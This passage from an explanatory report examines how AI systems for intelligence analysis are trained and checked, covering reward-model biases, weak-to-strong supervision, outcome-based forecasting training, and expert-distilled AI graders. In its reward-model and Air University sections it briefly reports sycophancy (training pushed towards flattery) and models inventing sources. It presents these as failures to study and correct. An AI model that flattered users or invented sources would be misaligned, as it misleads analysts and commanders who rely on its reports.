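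Training an AI system with such a reward model would encourage it to drop the expressions of uncertainty that the US tradecraft standards require. But the hedge in the experiment carried no information, whereas an analyst is supposed to give a likelihood and explain it. Reward models might score "likely, because we have only one source" higher, but someone would need to test that on real reports.

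Developers can reduce these biases. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal numbers that corresponded to hedging and removed it. The models then preferred direct answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged answers when they couldn't. The same method didn't work well for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost, which cut the rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. A developer working with analysts could add pairs in which a confident but unsupported draft loses to a cautious one.

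Corrections can overshoot, however. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them favouring long answers, now marked down correct long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing one bias, such as a preference for length, can push training towards another, such as flattery.

### When the student knows more than its supervisor

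A capable model already knows a lot before it sees any analyst's label, so it might do better than the people who train it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea by using a weaker AI model as the supervisor and a stronger one as the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a student about as capable as GPT-4, trained only on the labels of a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

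Suppose an analyst's errors have two parts. Her probabilities for sites are off by a random 20 points, depending on how tired she is, and she adds 15 points whenever a site has a double fence, which half of them do. Her mean squared error is 0.20² + 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.051. A model given only the images can't predict her tiredness, so those errors cancel out over many labels. But the fences are visible in the images, so the model learns to add the 15 points. Its mean squared error is about 0.011, all of it from her bias about fences.

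Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for a simple class of models. The student copies the errors it can represent and filters out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

They also prove that unlabelled cases and the supervisors' answers, however many there are, don't always let a developer tell these situations apart. As with a panel of analysts, disagreements between supervisors don't reveal the error they share. Known answers provide the missing information, and a developer may need fairly few of them to choose how much to trust each supervisor. The number needed depends on how many differences between supervisors are unresolved, which is at most two with three supervisors,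 and not on how complex the student is. Real language models are more complicated than the ones in the proof, but the result supports using scarce checked cases to compare analysts.

The 2025–26 experiments have narrowed the gap between training on weak labels and training on true ones. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activity whether each of its labels was right, then kept only those most likely to be right. On their general-knowledge test, the supervisor got 52.6% of questions right. The table shows how its largest student did.

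| Training labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Supervisor's labels, chosen at random | 86.0% |
| Labels on which two supervisors agreed | 85.1% |
| Supervisor's labels, filtered for trust | 87.1% |
| True answers | 87.0% |

The student model improved even when trained on randomly chosen labels from a supervisor that was wrong almost half the time, probably because training brought out knowledge it already had. Choosing labels on which two supervisors agreed worked no better for this student than choosing at random, though it helped students from another family of models.

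The filter needs true answers to questions of a similar type, and it worked less well when the type of task changed. It also uses the supervisor's internal activity, which a developer can't read in an analyst. The developer would have to predict an analyst's mistakes from other signs, such as past accuracy, stated confidence and where the evidence came from, and those predictions might be much worse than the filter's.

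In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described a further advance. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on true answers − supervisor)

Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on data about which chat answers people prefer and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding.

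Success on small models didn't carry over to a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how the supervisor's error rates vary from case to case, much as Dawid and Skene's method estimates error rates for each rater. The improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's own preferences was too crude.

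The supervisors in these experiments were all small AI models that made errors because they lacked ability. Analysts may be wrong for a different reason, such as an enemy's decoy, and a stronger student given the same images could be fooled too. A student can correct its supervisor only if it has independent evidence against the label. For a secret site, the student's general knowledge may include no such evidence, or may come from the same published assumptions the analysts learned.

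### Training on what happened

A developer can avoid experts' biases altogether by training on outcomes. A forecasting model is given a question and evidence from before a cutoff date, and it writes out its reasoning and a probability *p*. When the event has happened or failed to happen, the training program calculates a reward:

reward = −(*p* − outcome)²

This is the Brier score with the sign reversed. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, answering 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.30. A common training method then makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% answers, which scored above average. Bad reasoning can earn a high reward on one question if the outcome is surprising, but over many questions the expected reward is highest when the model gives the probability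 that the evidence supports.

Outcomes can be treated as very noisy labels with no bias. Suppose again that the evidence on a type of site warrants 60%, and that analysts' estimates share a ten-point bias and each have 15 points of noise. With *n* similar and independent cases, the expected squared error of the average label is 0.24/*n* for outcomes and 0.01 + 0.0225/*n* for analysts. The analysts' labels are therefore better until there are 22 cases, so their probabilities are still useful to an office with only a handful of resolved cases.

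*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early outcome training improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, but warns that long training can push a model's answers towards 0% or 100%. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports substantial gains in calibration and accuracy without human labels.

More recent systems also learn how to look for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model searched the web, with filters meant to block anything published after the cutoff. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40% and cut its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. It outperformed four larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced.

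*FutureWorld* (2026) removes the risk of leaked answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. It stores each forecast until the event resolves, then calculates the reward and updates the model. Three openly available models improved over successive days of training. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model to revise its forecasts across several dates, which is closer to how an analyst follows a crisis than making a single forecast.

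These results don't show whether the best AI forecasters in late 2026 are better than expert human forecasters. Afifi and colleagues compared AI models with one another, and *Future-as-Label* compared its models with untrained versions. For a fair comparison, human forecasters and AI models would have to answer the same unresolved questions on the same day. Researchers comparing AI with analysts would also have to decide whether the AI may read the analysts' classified evidence.

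Training on outcomes can't directly cover most of what analysts write, including explanations, many conditional forecasts, and judgments about sites that nobody ever inspects. Outcomes also can't determine which of two sound drafts a commander should prefer.

A model might learn general habits from public questions, such as starting with how often similar events happen, and apply them to the valley. That is plausible but untested. But betting sites choose questions that have clear answers and plenty of public information, and those questions don't involve an adversary trying to hide something like a missile depot from the forecaster.

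### AI that checks analysts' work

Intelligence agencies also want AI to find weaknesses in reports that people have written. IARPA's *REASON* describes a programme to build software that works like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. It would point an analyst to evidence she had missed, including evidence against her view, and help her see which explanation has the strongest support. Proposals were due in May 2023, and the plan includes independent tests of whether the software improves reports. The programme's page gives no results yet on whether such suggestions help.

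Testing AI-written summaries against the tradecraft standards also appears to be at an early stage. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question from an Air Force intelligence unit, which asks how to verify that a model's summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources. The unit notes that a model may invent sources or give different answers to the same input. Invented sources should be the easiest of these failures to catch because software can check whether each cited report exists, although checking whether the report supports the claim is harder.

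The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* (2025) comes closer to testing analytic skill. It tested how well 13 models could recognise, distinguish and describe patterns in data over time, a skill analysts need when they reconstruct events. Text-only models did worst, and those that could also read images did best. The models struggled to express uncertainty and to document how they reached their conclusions. Newer models may do better, and the test covers one skill that reports depend on, not the reports themselves.

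An AI that converts old reports into probabilities must also interpret words like "likely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions meant. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% in earlier studies of people. British analysts used that word very loosely, so no single number would translate it well.

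The comparison was with people in general, so it doesn't show how closely the models match intelligence analysts. The models also judged the words alone. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they treated the statement it described as true, an effect that was stronger in models than in people. Mandel raised the same problem about human readers of intelligence reports. A developer who uses AI to translate old reports should therefore test it on reports whose authors recorded their own numbers, as the Canadian analysts did.

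### Turning experts into an automated grader

In October 2026, the company Forum AI set out a method for copying experts' judgment into AI graders. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe four steps:

1. Senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors, judge examples of AI output and explain their reasoning in interviews.
2. A small group turns the recurring patterns into written standards with rating scales.
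3. Other experts apply the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settles their disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust an AI judge until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible.

They tested the method on how AI models report the news. The table gives results for answers that the engineers had not used to adjust the judge. Krippendorff's *α* measures agreement between two experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. F1 measures how well the AI judge reproduced the settled labels. Missed and wrongly assigned labels both lower it, and 1 is again perfect. Because the measures differ, an F1 higher than *α* doesn't mean that the AI was more consistent than the experts.

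| Judgment | Agreement between experts (*α*) | AI judge's match with experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts agreed fairly well, although their agreement on political lean fell just short of the company's own minimum of 0.67. The Melbourne raters who used ODNI's rubric agreed much less, perhaps partly because whether a source is a think tank or a newspaper is a narrower question than whether a report's sourcing is "fair" or "good".

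Goldfarb and colleagues claim that encoding experts' reasoning is the critical step and that prompting a capable model can't replace it. To test this, they asked two AI coding agents to build graders of source quality without expert labels. They then measured agreement about which sources were bad, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The expert-guided judge scored 0.79, and the agents' graders scored 0.03 and 0.30.

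This shows that a model agrees with experts more after it has been given their definitions and adjusted to their labels, which is useful but unsurprising. The other agents had to guess what the experts meant by a bad source, and had only one chance to revise their graders. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the interviews from that of the written standards or the labelled examples. Even the expert-guided judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores for the sourcing of whole answers.

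The whitepaper suggests that intelligence analysis may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy expertise. Kahneman and Klein were more doubtful, since they thought analysts got poor feedback on their long-term judgments. Former intelligence officials helped design the standards, but nobody tested the judge on an intelligence report. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that each new field needs its own experts and standards, that expert consensus isn't the same as truth, and that settling every disagreement hides real ambiguity. They have not yet published results for factual accuracy, which would matter most to an intelligence agency.

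The method is designed to make the AI judge copy the experts. Once the experts' standards are final, the engineers change only the judge, so they also tune it to match any bias the experts share. A grader built this way from ODNI evaluators' marks could apply the evaluators' standards to every draft an agency writes, far more than people could review. But if it had graded the 2002 Iraq Estimate from the text alone, it could not have detected how much the Estimate depended on Curveball.
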